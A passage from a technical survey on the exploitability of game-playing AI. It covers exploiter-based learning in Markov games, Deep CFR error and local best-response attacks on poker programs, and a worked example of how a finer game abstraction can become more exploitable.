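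*The Power of Exploiter* (Jin, Liu and Yu, 2021) builds an opponent of this kind into a learning algorithm for two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which both players' moves determine the next position. The algorithm keeps every value function consistent with the data. The main player chooses a policy that looks best under the most favourable of these functions, and a second learner, the exploiter, looks for the policy that does the most damage against the main player's policy. The two play each other, and the algorithm uses the result to discard some of the remaining functions.

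By the theorem, the main player gets close to an equilibrium after a number of games that grows only polynomially with the length of the game, the required accuracy and the multi-agent Bellman–Eluder dimension. Roughly, this dimension is how many times a learner that has fitted everything it has already seen can still predict badly in a new situation. For a table with one entry for each combination of position and move, the dimension can be as large as the number of entries. It can be very small for a class of functions with strong regularities, even if there are infinitely many positions.

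This theorem is the most direct answer to the coverage argument, because the exploiter searches for suitable data instead of the learner needing it in advance. But like the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, it assumes that the class of functions contains the correct values, which nobody can check for a network that plays Go. Nobody knows the dimension of a large Go network either, and the algorithm has to search through all the consistent functions, which isn't practical for neural networks.

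The conditions also depend on the algorithm, because the same error affects the bounds of different regret-minimizing algorithms differently. *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) extends an earlier theorem on how accurate a function approximator must be for average regret still to reach zero.

### Exact measurements in small games

In games small enough to compute an exact best response, exploitability usually falls as networks improve. Brown and colleagues found that larger networks reduced Deep CFR's final exploitability, up to a certain size. Training the network for more steps in each round also reduced it, which is consistent with the theorem because extra steps lower ε. Playing through less of the game in each round slowed progress but did not change the final exploitability. Neural fictitious self-play, a rival method, levelled off at an exploitability of 47 thousandths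 of a big blind, compared with 37 for Deep CFR.

Some ordinary training choices increased exploitability. When Brown and colleagues kept training one network instead of training a new one from scratch each round, final exploitability was about 50% higher. They suspect that a single network gets stuck as its targets change. When the memory kept only the most recent regrets, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full, even though it held data from many rounds. Keeping a random sample of all past regrets avoided this.

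Deep CFR's second network, which learns the average strategy, adds its own error to that of the first. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes the second network. Its program keeps the regret networks from earlier rounds and picks one at random for each game, which gives the same average strategy. This program was less exploitable than Deep CFR in poker and beat it in direct play.

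Schmid and colleagues measured the exploitability of Student of Games in Leduc poker and on a tiny Scotland Yard map. Each search depends on earlier searches in the same game, so the program has no single fixed policy to measure. They instead built 50 complete policies from different random seeds and calculated the exploitability of each. Exploitability fell quickly during training and fell further when the same network used more simulations per move. In their comparisons, standard reinforcement learning methods did not reliably become less exploitable with more training.

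More recent work suggests that those standard methods may have needed better tuning. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph and colleagues compared deep learning methods by exploitability on benchmark games. According to the summary in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), a generic policy-gradient method, which makes successful actions more likely, did as well as or better than methods based on CFR, fictitious play or growing lists of policies. It needed careful tuning and an added term that keeps its choices from becoming too predictable. Having a convergence proof therefore did not make an algorithm a safer choice in practice. But these games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and their size also makes it easier for self-play to reach most of the positions that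 matter.

### Searching for weaknesses in large games

Researchers use local best response to find a lower bound on a program's exploitability in no-limit hold'em. The attacker knows the program's action probabilities, so it can track which hands the program is likely to hold. At each turn it takes the action that would win the most if nobody bet again for the rest of the hand. Although crude, this attack beat several strong programs.

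| Program | Largest loss found (thousandths of a big blind per game) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| DeepStack | none |

Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1 each solve a simplified version of poker, called an abstraction, that merges similar hands and allows only certain bet sizes, whereas DeepStack combines a network with search. Moravčík and colleagues also tested a strategy that merged no hands but allowed only one bet size besides betting everything. Storing it took almost 2 terabytes, and computing it took about 14 processor-years. The attacker couldn't beat it with the permitted bets, but with other bet sizes it won 2.403 big blinds per game, more than three times what a player loses by folding every hand.

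The attacker lost at least 383 thousandths of a big blind per game to DeepStack in every setting. A simpler version of the attacker, which could only fold or call, lost 434 to Student of Games. These results show only that the two programs' flaws are harder to find than those of the abstraction programs. They do not put an upper bound on either program's exploitability, since a cleverer attacker might win.

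Direct matches did not reveal such differences. Slumbot and Act1 finished within 0.02 big blinds of each other when they played, but Act1 lost about 1.3 big blinds less in the local best-response tests.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) found a similar contrast between neural programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, in which each player builds a deck and plays cards from a hidden hand. The opponent's hand has about 2¹⁰¹ possibilities, too many for the searches in DeepStack and Student of Games, which have to list them. The leading program, ByteRL, uses a network without search. Rubin added a search that samples possible hidden cards, evaluates complete turns against each sample and plays the turn with the best average. This kind of search has no theoretical guarantee. It plans as if the hidden cards were visible in each sample, so it can rely on a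 plan that needs different moves for different cards.

Rubin then trained an attacker against each frozen program for 250 rounds, on a fixed set of 32 decks.

| Program | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search, 16 samples in the attack test | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search, 64 samples in the attack test | 56.6% | 69.3% |

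The first two programs were close to even in direct play but 28 points apart against an attacker. The comparison isn't perfect, because both search programs used 64 samples and had to guess the opponent's deck in the direct games, but knew the deck in the attack tests.

In the attack tests, which are comparable with one another, the program did worse when it searched with 64 samples than with 16. No theorem covers this type of search, so more of it is not guaranteed to make the program safer. But the figures are only lower bounds, as in Timbers and colleagues' tests, and the seven-point difference might have arisen because one attacker learned better than the other.

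### When a finer model is easier to exploit

A guarantee that exploitability goes to zero as the error does doesn't imply that each improvement makes a program less exploitable. In 2009, Kevin Waugh and colleagues found counterexamples using abstractions of a small poker game that they could solve exactly. An abstraction with finer distinctions sometimes produced a more exploitable strategy than a coarser one, even though the finer model was closer to the real game and its solution was exact within the model.

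A game with two options for each player shows how this can happen. The numbers are player 1's payoffs.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | −1 |

The value of the real game is 0, because player 1 can guarantee 0 with a₁ and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 with b₂. A coarse model that contains only a₁ and b₁ has the solution a₁, whose exploitability is 0. If we refine the model by adding a₂, the solution becomes a₂, because it wins 1 against b₁, the only reply in the model. In the real game, the opponent answers a₂ with b₂ and player 1 loses 1, so the refinement has raised exploitability from 0 to 1.

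The harm comes from giving player 1 a new option without giving the modelled opponent the reply that refutes it. If the model includes all the opponent's options, refining player 1's side cannot make the result worse, because the solution is the available policy with the smallest worst-case loss and the finer model contains every policy of the coarser one.

Self-play with a larger network can have the same problem if the extra size allows a policy that beats every opponent in training but loses to a reply that never comes up in training.

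Such reversals are unusual. In flop hold'em, Brown and colleagues found that coarser abstractions were more exploitable than finer ones, and that Deep CFR was about as exploitable as an abstraction with 3.6 million groups of decision points. The theorems are compatible with both outcomes because they set only an upper limit on exploitability. The limit falls as the error falls, but exploitability can still rise as long as it stays below the limit.
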